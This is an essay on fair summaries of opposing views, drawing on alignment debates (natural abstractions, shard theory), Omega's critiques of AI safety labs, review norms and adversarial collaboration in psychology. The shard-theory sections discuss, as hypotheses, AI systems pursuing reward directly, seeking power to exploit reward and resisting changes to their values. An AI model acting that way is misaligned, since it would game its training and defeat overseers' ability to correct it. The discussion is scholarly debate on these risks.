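Wentworth resisted the objection that his definitions depend on how one divides a system into parts. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. If we record their positions, we can work out from either one which side the other particle is on, so the information is redundant. Physicists also describe such pairs by their centre of mass and the distance between them. In that description, we can work out the side only from the centre of mass, so the redundancy disappears, although nothing about the particles has changed.

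Wentworth replied that the structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it up. Causes act locally, he argued, so a sensible variable describes a small region, and nobody would choose variables that mix five distant regions. The reviewer restated this argument before answering it, and remained tentatively sceptical because describing a large group of particles by its centre of mass also seems sensible. A physicist who joined the discussion had met a similar problem when trying to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction, and said that several researchers in that field also base their choice of variables on location in space. This shows that Wentworth's answer is respectable, but not that it works for concepts such as trees.

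Another reader tested redundancy on the number three, using a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor of the reader's room. No single object reveals that there are three. The reviewers had noticed a related gap. The theory does not directly cover mathematical ideas, but many of the concepts alignment researchers most want to define, such as agency, look more like mathematical ideas than like gears or trees.

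The remaining criticisms were about the agenda's usefulness and Wentworth's way of working.

| Criticism | Wentworth's answer |
|---|---|
| After more than three years there had been no major experiment, though he had expected to run some soon on three occasions in 2021 | He had run small checks on networks that read handwritten digits. He had much other evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, some of it hard to show to anyone else |
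| It is unclear that researchers need a theory of abstraction before they can define an AI's values | Outsiders should not find this clear yet. People come to see the need by trying to solve such problems and failing |
| A theory of abstraction is unlikely to speed up alignment research in general | He thought success more likely than the reviewers did, but agreed that the case for it was not obvious |
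| Researchers who reverse-engineer AI models are already learning what the models' internal parts represent | They have managed this mainly for small, simple parts, and the method breaks down for larger ones |
| His writing is too imprecise | Academics are rewarded for making work easy to defend, and he was trying to find the truth quickly. He accepted some of the criticism |

Two of these answers rely on evidence or experience that an outsider cannot inspect. Wentworth was probably honest about his reasons, but a critic can only wait for results.

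The two sides moved closer together on precision. The reviewer admitted to having put things in academic papers purely to make the papers easier to defend, and agreed that many academics should worry less about defensibility. But the reviewer also thought that greater precision would get Wentworth to true and useful results faster, and guessed that his style of argument would work for very few people in the long run. The reviewer agreed that current reverse-engineering methods struggle with larger parts of a model, but still did not understand how Wentworth meant to use his theory there, a gap already acknowledged in the review, and offered a best guess.

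### A good summary with doubtful effects

One of the three reviewers, who had argued with Wentworth in the comments, later said the review was still a very good summary and a good critique. The reviewer was proud of its breakdown into claims, which Wentworth seemed mostly to accept, but was less sure that the review had been useful.

The review was partly meant to correct newcomers to AI safety who were excited about natural abstractions and overestimated the agenda's progress. People later discussed the agenda much less, so the review mattered less both as a corrective and as an introduction. The reviewer listed possible reasons for the decline and thought some researchers might have become more pessimistic without saying so publicly. Any contribution the review made to that pessimism would count as a success, but nobody can now measure it.

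The reviewer also regretted that the review never made clear how much less optimistic they were than Wentworth about the agenda. The two hardly seemed to disagree in the comments, yet the reviewer still found Wentworth's writing about the agenda "wildly more optimistic" than their own view. A critic who lists many separate gaps invites a separate answer to each, and Wentworth could fully accept several of the criticisms without saying how likely he thought the whole agenda was to succeed. Asking both sides for that probability would have exposed the disagreement. The reviewer would now concentrate on a few key points and worry less about being comprehensive.

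One reader repeatedly returned to the summary to explain the hypothesis, and was glad to have a single post to share. Another, who had only skimmed it, was still confused by the basic claim that "most cognitive systems" learn similar abstractions. This reader wanted to know which systems counted, and pointed out that someone could dismiss any counterexample by saying that the claim was only about most systems. The reviewers had reported that Wentworth had not settled this, so their summary accurately reflected a vagueness in the agenda.

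### Soares's unfinished restatement

Nate Soares of MIRI published his own review of Wentworth's work soon afterwards, though he had started it much earlier. He was interested in the agenda because he had independently developed a similar hope at MIRI, which he explained using the example of a box of gas. Predicting the speed of one particle after a long time requires either almost perfect knowledge of every particle or just the average energy. A being somewhat smarter than us would find no better concept than energy for this, short of simulating the whole box. Soares hoped that concepts like "tree" and "window" might turn out to be a little like energy, so that an AI would have to use them too.

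Soares and Wentworth had once arranged to share a flight across the United States. Airline mishaps stretched the journey to about 36 hours, and Soares spent it questioning Wentworth about his research. They also argued at length online.

The clearest result concerned a side issue, Wentworth's claim that a market is a better model of intelligence than a single agent, partly because markets pass up certain gains. In Soares's example, an alien offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. It then offers one in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1, and Bob refuses. If they had accepted both deals, each would have gained $2. Soares objected that capable people would take both deals and settle up between themselves, or sign a contract before they knew which of them each deal would favour.

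Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, which Soares called rare. Soares had made the same point several times in abstract terms, but got it across only after he reduced Wentworth's claim to an example with two people and two deals. This is a good reason to restate a view in concrete terms, even when its proponent has already stated it well in abstract terms.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) combines a public debate between Wentworth and Yudkowsky with a conversation between Wentworth and Soares the next morning. Soares wrote both parts in his own voice and invented the specific examples that Wentworth's character uses. Soares asked Wentworth whether he agreed with the dialogue, and Wentworth said he didn't think it "importantly misrepresented" his views at any point. This is a weaker endorsement than Dennett asks for, but Soares's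 task was harder than writing a summary because he had to guess which examples Wentworth would have chosen.

He wanted to understand the theory of natural abstractions, restate it simply and find the exact point where it failed, as he had done with the market. After about a year he gave up and published what he called poorly organised and undigested reasons for being unimpressed. He apologised to Wentworth for the delay and said that Chan, Lang and Jenner had written the better review.

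His main objection was that one of Wentworth's theorems works only for an infinite number of variables, which he learned while testing it on simple cases. He asked how it could apply to windows, since there are only finitely many of them. He thought the theorem could probably be repaired, and wanted to see the repaired version.

Soares also included part of an old online chat about the theorem that Lang later proved. In it, he argued that the theorem assumes what most needs explaining, which is that a short summary of the data exists. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and thanked him. Hardly anyone else could have known about this concession until Soares published the chat. Meanwhile, newcomers were reading Wentworth's optimistic posts, and Lang was writing out a careful proof of the same theorem. Lang might have done so anyway, since a proof is useful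 whatever the theorem assumes. But Soares could have published both this objection and the windows objection a year earlier, in a page or two, because neither depended on the full restatement he was trying to finish.

### Whether Wentworth had oversold his results

Wentworth also commented on a draft of Soares's review. Soares had suggested a kinder reading of Wentworth's claims, in which Wentworth had some beliefs and some loosely related mathematics, and never meant the mathematics to persuade anyone. This was in effect a steelman of Wentworth's conduct, but he rejected it as inaccurate and supplied a quotation. If he had not seen the draft, readers might have accepted this reading.

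The argument that followed was about how Wentworth had presented his results. One reader had asked him about his progress every month or two, had always heard that the mathematics wasn't yet robust, and did not feel misled. Soares replied that Wentworth had given him similar warnings but had still oversold the results. He thought Wentworth had not understood the limits of his own theorems. Wentworth answered that the conversations happened when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak, partly because of Soares's input, and that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be. He doubted that this fully explained why Soares and the other reader had such different impressions.

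Nobody in either discussion of natural abstractions accused the critics of attacking a straw man. Wentworth disputed their judgments but raised no important objection to their account of his beliefs. The most disputed description was his own account of how much he had proved.

### Shard theory and Chan's nine theses

In reinforcement learning, developers reward an AI system for good actions, and many alignment researchers fear that the system will end up pursuing the reward itself. Pope and Turner argue that a reward mainly strengthens the computations that led to it, in similar situations. A baby who reaches for juice and then tastes something sweet becomes more likely to seek juice when it is nearby. Shard theorists use the word "shard" for a learned influence on decisions that becomes active only in certain contexts, and they see an agent as a collection of shards that push for different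 plans. If they are right, developers might give an AI good values by choosing its experiences and rewards well, without having to write down a perfect goal.

Chan, who posts as LawrenceC, condensed shard theory into nine theses in December 2022, three months before the review of Wentworth's work. He had discussed the theory with Turner several times, and two other people had given him substantial comments. He warned that, as an outsider, he was probably misrepresenting the shard theorists in a few places. He explained the theses before giving his reservations about them.

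Soares, who had already criticised shard theory, gave Chan a $3,000 prize for this summary. He also planned to look for other skilful distillations and to offer between $1,000 and $10,000 for those he liked. Few people have offered money for an accurate description of somebody else's agenda.

Some of the theses are much bolder than others. One is that most shards are directed at things in the agent's picture of the world, such as juice, rather than at raw sensations. Another is that developers can reliably shape an AI's final values by varying what they reward and when. Chan doubted that this would be easy in practice.

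He was also unsure of the claim that an AI's design has relatively little effect on its values, so that two different kinds of neural network given the same data in the same order would end up with similar values. He pointed to small networks that had learned a simple form of arithmetic by combining waves of different frequencies. One design used three to five main frequencies, while another of about the same size used up to 50. The example involves arithmetic rather than values, but it shows that networks of different designs can learn the same task in different ways.

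Chan's most basic complaint was that he did not know how to identify a shard in a neural network, or even in himself. He asked the shard theorists for a working definition and for experiments on small networks. A proponent cannot fix a problem like this by correcting a critic's summary.

### Errors and arguments in the comments

Most of the people who corrected Chan's summary in the comments were defending other theories. To explain what was new about shard theory, Chan had contrasted it with Steven Byrnes's neuroscience-inspired model, saying that shard theory allows only rewards, learning algorithms and a few simple reactions to be built in from the start. Byrnes replied that he more or less agreed with that claim, so it could not be what separated the two theories. Another writer, whose model of the mind involves many "subagents", said that some subagents in his model were also inactive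 most of the time and learned through reinforcement. Chan apologised for not having read that work.

Talking to Turner could not have prevented these mistakes, because Chan had got someone else's view wrong. Anyone who asks a proponent to approve a summary should also ask the other people whose views it describes to check the comparisons.

A longer argument concerned the theory itself. Chan thought that training an AI on many tasks would favour systems that pursue reward directly, because systems that pursue an imperfect substitute would score lower on some of the tasks. One commenter answered that programmers don't want this outcome and would design the training to avoid it. He compared a well-trained AI to a person who has never tried cocaine and avoids it because they know it would be addictive. Chan called the point about programmers a decent objection, but still thought it quite likely,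 though nowhere near inevitable, that a system would seek power and then exploit its reward.

A defender of shard theory went further and disputed that selecting systems for high reward produces systems that care about reward. He gave a chance of about 2 to 5 per cent that AI systems would make decisions mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, and about 60 per cent that reward would matter to them at least somewhat for its own sake. An opponent argued that trained systems maximise reward on the tasks they practise, and would still roughly do so in similar situations afterwards. The defender largely accepted that this correlation would hold in similar situations, but thought little could be inferred from it about what such a system would want. He denied that systems maximise reward even on the tasks they practise, and imagined a bug in the computer game StarCraft that would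 give a huge reward to any player who made 300 precise moves in a row. A system in training would almost certainly never stumble on the sequence, so training could not reinforce it, and the system would go on playing ordinary StarCraft for a much lower reward.

They did not resolve the question, but because Chan's summary had given them a numbered claim to discuss, they argued about what training does and hardly at all about what shard theory says.

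### Lang's separate summary

Lang wrote his own breakdown of shard theory without first reading Chan's, so that his would be more independent. He had noticed that he and others kept asking whether they agreed with shard theory, as if it were a single claim. He divided it into ten claims, six of which do not mention shards. He said he fully agreed with two of the ten, tentatively agreed with two more, and was unsure about the rest.

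Turner commented on an early version, but one misreading remained. Lang reported the claim that reinforcement learning produces "actors, not graders", and objected that some well-known systems do grade possible actions before choosing one. A commenter explained that Turner meant an AI whose plans are about its own internal grader, so that it aims for a high grade instead of what the grade was meant to measure. Turner had no objection to systems that only use grades to choose actions. For example, a chess program that scores its moves contains a grader, but its plans are about things on the board, such as the opponent's queen. Lang replied that he had misunderstood Turner and basically agreed with the corrected claim.

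He knew that his summary was also vague on whether advanced AI would choose actions for their consequences. He could not say exactly what shard theorists believed about this, so he described his own view instead. In a note he admitted that he could have asked Turner or Pope but was impatient to finish. This was reasonable, since he said where he was uncertain, but readers who wanted to criticise the theory on this point still had nothing definite to criticise.

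### Soares against Turner on diamonds

Soares's critique of shard theory came before both summaries. Turner had described how developers might train an AI to care about diamonds, as a simple stand-in for human values. The AI would start by walking up to a diamond and progress to simulated chess and difficult mazes, and each completed task would end with a diamond and a reward. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), Soares raised four objections, explaining that a brief response was better than none:

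- Training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot, and adding tasks that require thought would also teach the AI other goals.
- The AI might come to value something close to diamonds, such as glittering things.
- Once it could reflect on its own values, nobody could predict which of them would survive.
- The original problem, which came from MIRI, was to build an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing, and Turner's AI would at best make some diamonds along with much else.

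In several replies, Turner disputed Soares's reading of his post. He said he had included the chess and the mazes precisely to make the AI think. He also said Soares had looked for an answer about reflection in the wrong section. Turner had addressed it in the next two, where he argued that an AI that already cares mainly about diamonds would reject any change to its values that led to fewer diamonds. Nor, he said, had he ever claimed to solve MIRI's problem. His post had described an AI that cares only about diamonds as unnatural, and he thought MIRI had been wrong to choose that problem.

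Soares could have found all three points by rereading the post, or Turner could have pointed them out in a few minutes if he had seen a summary. But these points did not fully answer the critique. Turner accepted that the AI might fail to form the right value, and called this one of the main ways he expected his story to go wrong. He also still considered the worry about reflection unresolved. The real disagreement was over whether an AI with a strong desire for diamonds would keep that desire after reflecting on it, and Turner gave a specific argument that it would.

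Soares thought he was the one being misunderstood. In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making*, he complained that people respond to his description of the diamond problem with training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some situations. He meant the problem as a way to learn how to aim a mind at a target at all. He and Turner were therefore answering different questions under the same name, and agreeing on a one-sentence statement of the question would have saved them both some effort.

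People who later rely on a critique may not see corrections made in the comments. One reader who disliked shard theory said that Soares's post captured many of his own objections and had saved him some writing on several occasions. Anyone he sent to the post would read Soares's mistakes first and might never read Turner's corrections.

### Why Turner stopped writing

Turner later said he had published little more about shard theory because he got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material. People kept telling him that everybody already knew this, or that they had invented it long ago, and he felt "gaslit" because they did not seem to understand what he was saying. He also felt he was failing to convey many of his intuitions. Theory came to seem less important to him too, because he had not yet confirmed by experiment that real AI systems develop several shards. He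 decided to look for results instead, and later found what he considered evidence of several shards in a network trained to solve mazes.

The complaint that shard theory was nothing new shows how a summary can reduce a theory to something the critic already believes. One critic thought that shard theory mostly repackaged a common assumption in machine learning, that neural networks are just collections of rules of thumb. Turner had always taken that assumption to mean shallow statistical tricks, whereas his theory was about how rules of thumb might interlock and gradually build up into intelligence. A critic who equates the two misses the part Turner cared about, and will sincerely believe that everyone already knew the theory.

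Turner's account gives only his side, and it does not show that careless critics drove him away. One reason he gave was the lack of experiments. In another discussion he said that he was worn out by arguing about theory on LessWrong and thought his time was better spent on empirical work at Google DeepMind. He later noticed that more people had valued the shard theory posts than he had realised at the time. Someone offered to interview him and write the introductory material for him. But a critic in the same discussion complained that shard theorists had not answered basic objections to their approach, and Turner's withdrawal made an answer less likely.

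The summaries stayed in use. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a later discussion prompted by models that write out their reasoning, begins with Chan's nine theses, and one participant recommends Lang's breakdown as well. Another participant had long objected that the most goal-directed shards would eventually take over the agent. He then saw from Chan's list that the theory itself predicts this, and wondered whether his objection had ever been a criticism of it. He was still unsure whether shard theory is supposed to hold after the takeover, and was rereading the old posts to find out. Lang's breakdown is relevant to his question because it includes the speculative claim that, late in training, the shards might bargain with one another until the AI acts on a single consistent set of goals.

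## Showing criticism to its target before publication

Dewey showed MIRI a draft of his review in 2017, and Wentworth read a draft of the review of natural abstractions. Those critics signed their work and had spent hours talking to the people they were writing about. In 2023 anonymous critics also sent out drafts, and one organisation they had written about called the result a hit piece.

### Omega's critiques of Redwood and Conjecture

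The series *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) appeared on the EA Forum under the name Omega. It had two main authors, one senior and one junior. They would have liked to sign it but believed this would be professionally unwise.

They began at the end of March with Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021 that had received about $21 million. Omega argued that Redwood had too few experienced machine learning researchers, published too little of its work and had a culture that burned people out. Omega had sent Redwood a draft and thanked it for corrections, but did not say what these were or how many days Redwood had to make them. In one visible result of the exchange, Omega noted in brackets that Redwood disagreed with the claim that its leaders did not treat work culture or diversity as priorities.

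Readers found more mistakes over the next few days. Omega had claimed that Redwood received much more funding than any other nonprofit lab Open Philanthropy supported. One reader pointed out that OpenAI had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy as a nonprofit. The Omega member who replied had not known that OpenAI was ever a nonprofit. Omega also removed a complaint about unwelcome flirting at Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for several AI safety groups, after the person who had reported the flirting explained that it happened somewhere else.

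Redwood could not easily have caught either mistake, because it had no special knowledge of OpenAI's grants and could not know where an anonymous source's story had taken place. Targets can mainly check claims about themselves, which is also why talking to Turner had not stopped Chan from misdescribing Byrnes's theory. When a reader suggested concrete steps the post could have recommended, Omega said that with more time it would have shown the final version to a few people outside Redwood, who would have caught such gaps. They might also have caught the mistake about OpenAI.

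Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, publicly defended its most criticised project. Redwood had tried to train a language model never to describe anyone getting hurt, and had fallen well short. Steinhardt thought Redwood had chosen a worthwhile problem but persisted too long with methods that weren't working. Omega agreed and promised to distinguish more clearly between the problem and the methods. Steinhardt's comment also led some of Omega's contributors to think more highly of Redwood's chief technology officer as a researcher.

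Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, thanked the authors and said he shared many of their concerns, though he had important disagreements. He also posted notes he had been making for months about Redwood's problems. In another comment, Thomas objected to treating $20 million as the cost of Redwood's research, since about a third of the money was for running Constellation. Omega's post had mentioned this, but readers were evidently missing it, so Omega made it more prominent and recommended using $14 million instead.

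Omega spent at least 50 hours writing the Redwood post and at least 10 more answering comments. These figures don't show how much of that time went into dealing with Redwood's corrections.

### Conjecture's answer

The second instalment of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published in June, was harsher. It criticised Conjecture, a London start-up that had raised about $10 million, mainly from commercial investors. Omega called the company's research low quality and advised most people to work elsewhere. It also questioned the trustworthiness of the chief executive, Connor Leahy, partly based on sources it could not name. Omega had sent Conjecture a draft before publication, and it printed the company's full reply at the end of the post.

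Conjecture's leaders refused to answer point by point. They complained that the draft contained inaccuracies, criticized strategies they had dropped, and described private conversations too vaguely for anyone to respond. They also believed that most of it came from confidential discussions with grantmakers in August 2022. They asked Omega to start again by asking them about their plans and beliefs, and to write its summary afterwards. This is close to asking for a proponent-endorsed summary, although Conjecture asked only after seeing a draft it disliked.

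Omega declined to rewrite the post, replying that more than 90 per cent of it came from public information and the authors' own impressions. It also said it had no time for the public debate Conjecture offered. It made the section on Leahy more neutral, stated more clearly that he had publicly admitted an error in a student project, and removed two details that might have come from the confidential discussions, but it kept its main conclusions. The two sides disagreed less about the research than their tone suggests, since Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak and had already said so publicly.

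Readers' comments led to larger changes. One reader, Marius, thought it unfair to fault Conjecture's posts for falling short of a conference publication, when Conjecture had labelled most of them preliminary and was trying many ideas in the hope that one would succeed. Omega added a paragraph about this kind of strategy and a section on the team's earlier record. After several readers questioned its advice about jobs, Omega described the few people for whom Conjecture might be the best choice. It made these changes within four days and listed them in a public log.

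Marius also changed his mind, in an exchange with Rohin, another bystander. Marius had argued that advising people against an employer needs much stronger evidence than recommending one. Rohin replied that an organisation will point out errors in the case against working there, while nobody has much reason to correct errors in the case for it. Marius then decided that Omega's advice was appropriate but badly worded, an unusually clear concession for an argument about an organisation.

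Sharing the draft mainly earned Omega trust, which was valuable because nobody could check its authors' identities or sources. One reader, who found much of the Conjecture post vague and overconfident, still called sharing both drafts a very good sign and later described it as strong evidence of good faith. Another reader thought sharing a draft was not enough and wanted Omega to drop most of its complaints and have a real conversation with Conjecture about Conjecture's growth, its profit motive and how easily its leaders could abandon their secrecy policy.

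### A week's notice

The blogger Jeff Kaufman argued in 2023 that critics in the effective altruism community should generally let an organisation read a draft before they publish it. Without notice, its staff must either drop other work to reply at once, perhaps over a weekend, or reply late and accept that many people will only ever see the criticism. He suggested giving a week's notice, and said that critics need not change anything in response and can refuse if the organisation keeps asking for more time.

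Kaufman's example of good practice was a critique of the Happier Lives Institute, which had estimated how much a patient's therapy benefits the rest of the household. The critic sent the institute a draft, and the institute published a detailed reply at the same time as the critique. When asked for a case where lack of notice did harm, Kaufman cited a post about Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. The post questioned a $1.6 million payment from the charity's climate fund to a consultancy and read like an exposé of corruption. Founders Pledge replied quickly, but Kaufman thought a slower reply would have left many readers with a worse opinion of the charity. The post's author agreed that this opinion would have been wrong.

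A commenter asked why organisations couldn't respond after publication. He argued that if people form opinions so firmly that no correction can shift them, the community should fix that habit instead of asking critics to work around it. He is right that the habit is at fault, but critics have to deal with readers as they are now, and most readers won't come back to check for a reply.

Kaufman admitted that his rule would prevent some good posts. He wrote his own essay in one sitting and knew that waiting sometimes makes him lose the will to finish. *Productive criticism*, another contribution to the forum's discussion, describes a worse delay. Its author knew of several critics who had shown a draft to the target and been drawn into long private exchanges, and suspected that some such critics never publish. The author wanted to keep the practice as a soft norm that critics could override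 when time was short, and didn't want anyone to pressure critics into revising their drafts.

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, objected that people who feel an organisation has harmed or tricked them may stay silent if they have to write to it first. He remembered feeling so disliked by his professors at university that he couldn't bring himself to hand in a problem set he had finished. Public criticism of CFAR and MIRI had helped him judge how bad things had and hadn't been there, and he thought some of it would have been much harder to write under Kaufman's rule. He also worried that once giving notice is normal, readers will assume that critics who skip it are acting in bad faith and ignore what they found.

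Kaufman exempted anyone who feared retaliation or had already had a bad experience with the organisation. But critics often can't tell in advance how an organisation will behave, and its honesty may be what they are criticising. Using the exemption is also awkward, because a critic who explains why she gave no notice is making another public accusation against the organisation. One commenter concluded that notice helps when an organisation is genuinely trying to respond well but otherwise does harm, and that forcing an uncertain author to decide beforehand does further harm.

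The rule makes most sense for small organisations whose staff know the critic. Another commenter said that customers have no obligation to show Amazon a complaint about a parcel before publishing it.

### Who bears the cost

An organisation that receives a draft can have a paid employee answer it. The critic usually works in her spare time and may later want a job or a grant from the people she criticises. Omega cited the risk of retaliation as its reason for staying anonymous, which also meant giving up any credit for the work.

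*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply to Omega, objected to anonymous criticism by appealing to the right to face one's accuser. Its author accepted anonymous whistleblowing, but thought it open to obvious abuse when unnamed people advise an organisation to stop hiring, or its funders to stop paying, until the organisation has answered them. Sending the draft to Conjecture only partly met this objection, because Leahy could answer Omega's claims about him but couldn't find out who had made them or check whether they had a grudge.

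Sending a draft can also endanger the critic's anonymity. Conjecture's leaders compared Omega's text with what they had said in private and concluded that either someone had leaked the discussions or one of the authors had taken part in them. Omega disputed this account, but such a guess, if correct, could identify a junior researcher before the critique was published. She would then be under pressure to withdraw it while nobody else knew it existed.

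A safer option is to send the target only the descriptive part of the critique. Omega's post had a separate section, meant to be factual, on Conjecture's funding, products, staff and history. Omega could have asked the company to correct that section without revealing any accusations or hinting at its sources. Conjecture would then have had no chance to object to the tone of the criticism or prepare a reply, so this option protects critics but is somewhat less fair to their targets. It suits criticism of research better than accusations against a person, who should have a chance to answer before the public reads them.

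The strain on critics continues after publication. In *Omega's Shortform*, a reader who strongly disagreed with both critiques said he was sorry that the pushback felt stressful and offered to comment on future drafts, which Omega accepted. This reader and a reader of the second critique had each considered posting their own substantial concerns about Conjecture but had not done so, and the latter felt that Omega's critique had made his post unnecessary. Omega planned further posts on Constellation and on Anthropic, an AI company, and promised to show Redwood the Constellation post in advance. Another reader later regretted that the series had not continued.

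### Rules at conferences and journals

Academic peer review lets authors respond to criticism without requiring critics to contact them personally. In recent years, the machine learning conference NeurIPS has told reviewers to begin with a short summary, free of criticism, that the paper's authors should generally agree with. This builds Rapoport's first principle into the review form. But reviewers judge for themselves whether the authors would accept the summary, so it is a weaker check than an endorsement.

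Authors see the summary before anyone decides whether to accept the paper. NeurIPS (2025) gave them a week in late July to reply to their reviews and another week to discuss them with the reviewers. The reviewers then spent a week talking to an area chair, the person who oversees a group of papers, and authors learned the result in mid-September. Reviewers whose work was late or poor could lose access to the reviews of their own papers. Omega and Conjecture had no area chair, so when Conjecture said the post relied on confidential discussions and Omega said it mostly didn't, readers had to decide whom to believe.

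NeurIPS (2026) also asks authors to state what kind of contribution they are making, and gives reviewers different guidelines for each kind. One category is for highly novel ideas that are too broad for a single paper to validate, and it sets a high standard for significance and originality. Many alignment agendas would fit this description. Marius complained that Omega had judged Conjecture's preliminary reports by the standards of the wrong category. Critics are less likely to make that mistake if an organisation states its category in advance. The organisation also can't then wait until a project has failed to call it exploratory.

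Journals are less open to criticism of a paper once they have published it. In 2022 Tom Hardwicke and colleagues reported on the policies of 330 leading journals, 15 in each of 22 disciplines. Of these, 207 accepted letters or comments criticising papers they had published, and many set strict limits on length and timing. The median limits were 1,000 words and 12 weeks after publication, and in clinical medicine they were 400 words and four weeks.

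Some journals also require critics to contact the authors first. *Nature*, for example, has asked critics to write to the original paper's authors and submit the correspondence with their comment. The authors may clear up a misunderstanding in a single email, but a critic with a four-week deadline who waits two weeks for an answer loses half her time.

Hardwicke and colleagues then took a random sample of 2,066 research articles from 2018, all from journals that accepted criticism. Only 39 of them, or 1.9 per cent, had attracted a published critique. Authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques. In 41 of those replies they maintained that their conclusions had not changed, so at most three conceded that a conclusion was wrong. Wentworth seems to have conceded more than most of them, though he too gave up supporting arguments and kept his main hypothesis.

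### Ten failed replications, revised by experts

When an experiment fails to replicate, the original researchers often say the new team did it wrong, much as a proponent says a critic has attacked the wrong view. Psychologists have tested this complaint on a large scale.

In 2015, researchers reported that they had repeated 100 published psychology studies and got the original result in fewer than half. A reply led by Daniel Gilbert pointed out that some of the repeats differed a good deal from the originals. In one case, Israelis had imagined the consequences of military service in the original study, while Americans imagined the consequences of a honeymoon in the repeat. Gilbert and his colleagues also calculated that the repeats succeeded about 60 per cent of the time when the original authors had endorsed the plan, and about 15 per cent of the time when they had not.

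This comparison seems to show that endorsement matters a great deal, but researchers who privately suspect that their result is fragile may be quicker to find fault with a plan for repeating it. To separate the two explanations, someone had to fix the plans that the original authors had disliked and see whether the results improved.

For Many Labs 5 (2020), Charles Ebersole and a large group of colleagues chose ten replications from an earlier set of 100. In all ten, the original authors had raised concerns before data collection began, and only one had found a statistically significant effect. The researchers revised each plan and sent it for formal review by experts, including original authors, before collecting new data. They then ran the old and revised plans side by side, in three to nine laboratories for each study. The median study had about 1,280 participants, enough to detect much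 smaller effects than the originals had reported.

They measured each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no effect.

| | Median correlation across the ten studies |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| First repeats, reported in 2015 | 0.11 |
| Old plans, run again | 0.04 |
| Plans revised after expert review | 0.05 |

In a simple experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.37 means a random person from the treated group would outscore a random person from the other group about 71 per cent of the time. At 0.05 this falls to about 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. In the direct comparison, the revised plans raised the correlation by 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the method of analysis. When the researchers combined all the evidence, including the original studies, the effects were on average 78 per cent smaller than first reported.

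The experts' objections may have been sincere and even correct, but addressing them made almost no difference to the results. Such a complaint therefore isn't automatically credible, even from the person who knows the work best. The study is much weaker evidence that expert corrections never matter, because if most of the ten effects hardly exist, no plan could have found them, however good the advice. To learn how much the advice helps, researchers would also have to revise poor plans for studying effects they know are real.

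Although none of the original findings held up at close to their original size, the review was still useful because researchers who have helped correct a plan can't easily blame it afterwards. Critics of an alignment agenda can gain the same advantage by getting a proponent to endorse a summary, as Lind's critic did when Lind signed one that committed her to checking answers piece by piece.

The comparison with alignment is limited because corrections change different things in the two fields. The psychologists mostly agreed on the claim, for instance that a certain message makes people more likely to cheat, and disagreed about how to test it. Proponents of alignment agendas more often say that the critic has the claim itself wrong. Christiano's explanation that he didn't rely on exact imitation meant that several paragraphs of Yudkowsky's argument addressed a position he didn't hold. Revising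 an experimental plan has no comparable effect. Omega's critiques were closer to the psychology studies, because correcting a funding figure or softening a passage about Leahy didn't change its verdicts.

Psychologists can also run two versions of a plan on hundreds of people and compare the numbers, but a critic's arguments produce no such data. Nobody could change the hypothesis once the laboratories had started collecting data, whereas the proponent of an agenda can read a draft, see that an objection is right, and revise the agenda before the criticism is published. This is good for the research, but readers will then find the critic attacking a view that the proponent no longer holds, and they may never learn that the draft changed the proponent's mind.

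## Adversarial collaborations in psychology and consciousness research

In Many Labs 5, the original authors only reviewed plans that other researchers had written. Opponents in an adversarial collaboration also agree beforehand how to interpret the results, so a critic who takes part has to understand the opposing view and name a result that would count against her own view.

### Kahneman's procedure

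The best-known version of the method comes from Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics. According to American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025), he complained in 2003 that scientists who argue without structure or standards are needlessly hostile and get little done. He had already tried an alternative. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) presented adversarial collaboration as a new way to settle scientific disputes. Four months later the journal printed an *Erratum* (2001) because Edwin Locke had pointed out that he had done much the same with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, in a 1988 paper on goal setting.

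Mellers and her co-authors adapted a protocol of Kahneman's in light of their own mistakes. Their advice comes to this:

1. Instead of writing a critique, propose joint research. If the differences run deep, ask a colleague whom both sides trust to act as arbiter.
2. Agree on a first study that tests the opposing claims.
3. Before collecting data, have each side name results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and say how it would interpret results it does not expect. The arbiter keeps the record, so nobody can misremember it.
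4. Accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more.
5. Give the arbiter control of the data, with the right to publish alongside one side if the other backs out.
6. Publish together. Opponents who still disagree each write a discussion of limited length.
7. Work quickly and to deadlines, because delays cause quarrels.

The third step resembles the search for a double crux but is less demanding, because each opponent can name a different result, and that result only has to shift their opinion.

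### The Linda experiments

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky had told people about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky explained that people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist.

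In later versions, researchers asked one group how many women like Linda were bank tellers, and another how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group gave higher numbers. Ralph Hertwig suspected that some of them had made no mistake. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everyone in either group, and "bank tellers and feminists" can be read the same way. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists" to rule out that reading. He predicted that the error would then disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

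In the first experiment, participants also estimated the number of high school teachers, and Kahneman's prediction held. Hertwig then proposed dropping the extra category, and the error disappeared with his wording. On his turn, Kahneman added five extra categories and had people rank them all first, which brought the error back. The table gives the average estimates per 100 women like Linda.

| Experiment | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
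|---|---|---|---|
| First: one extra category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second: no extra category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third: five extra categories | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

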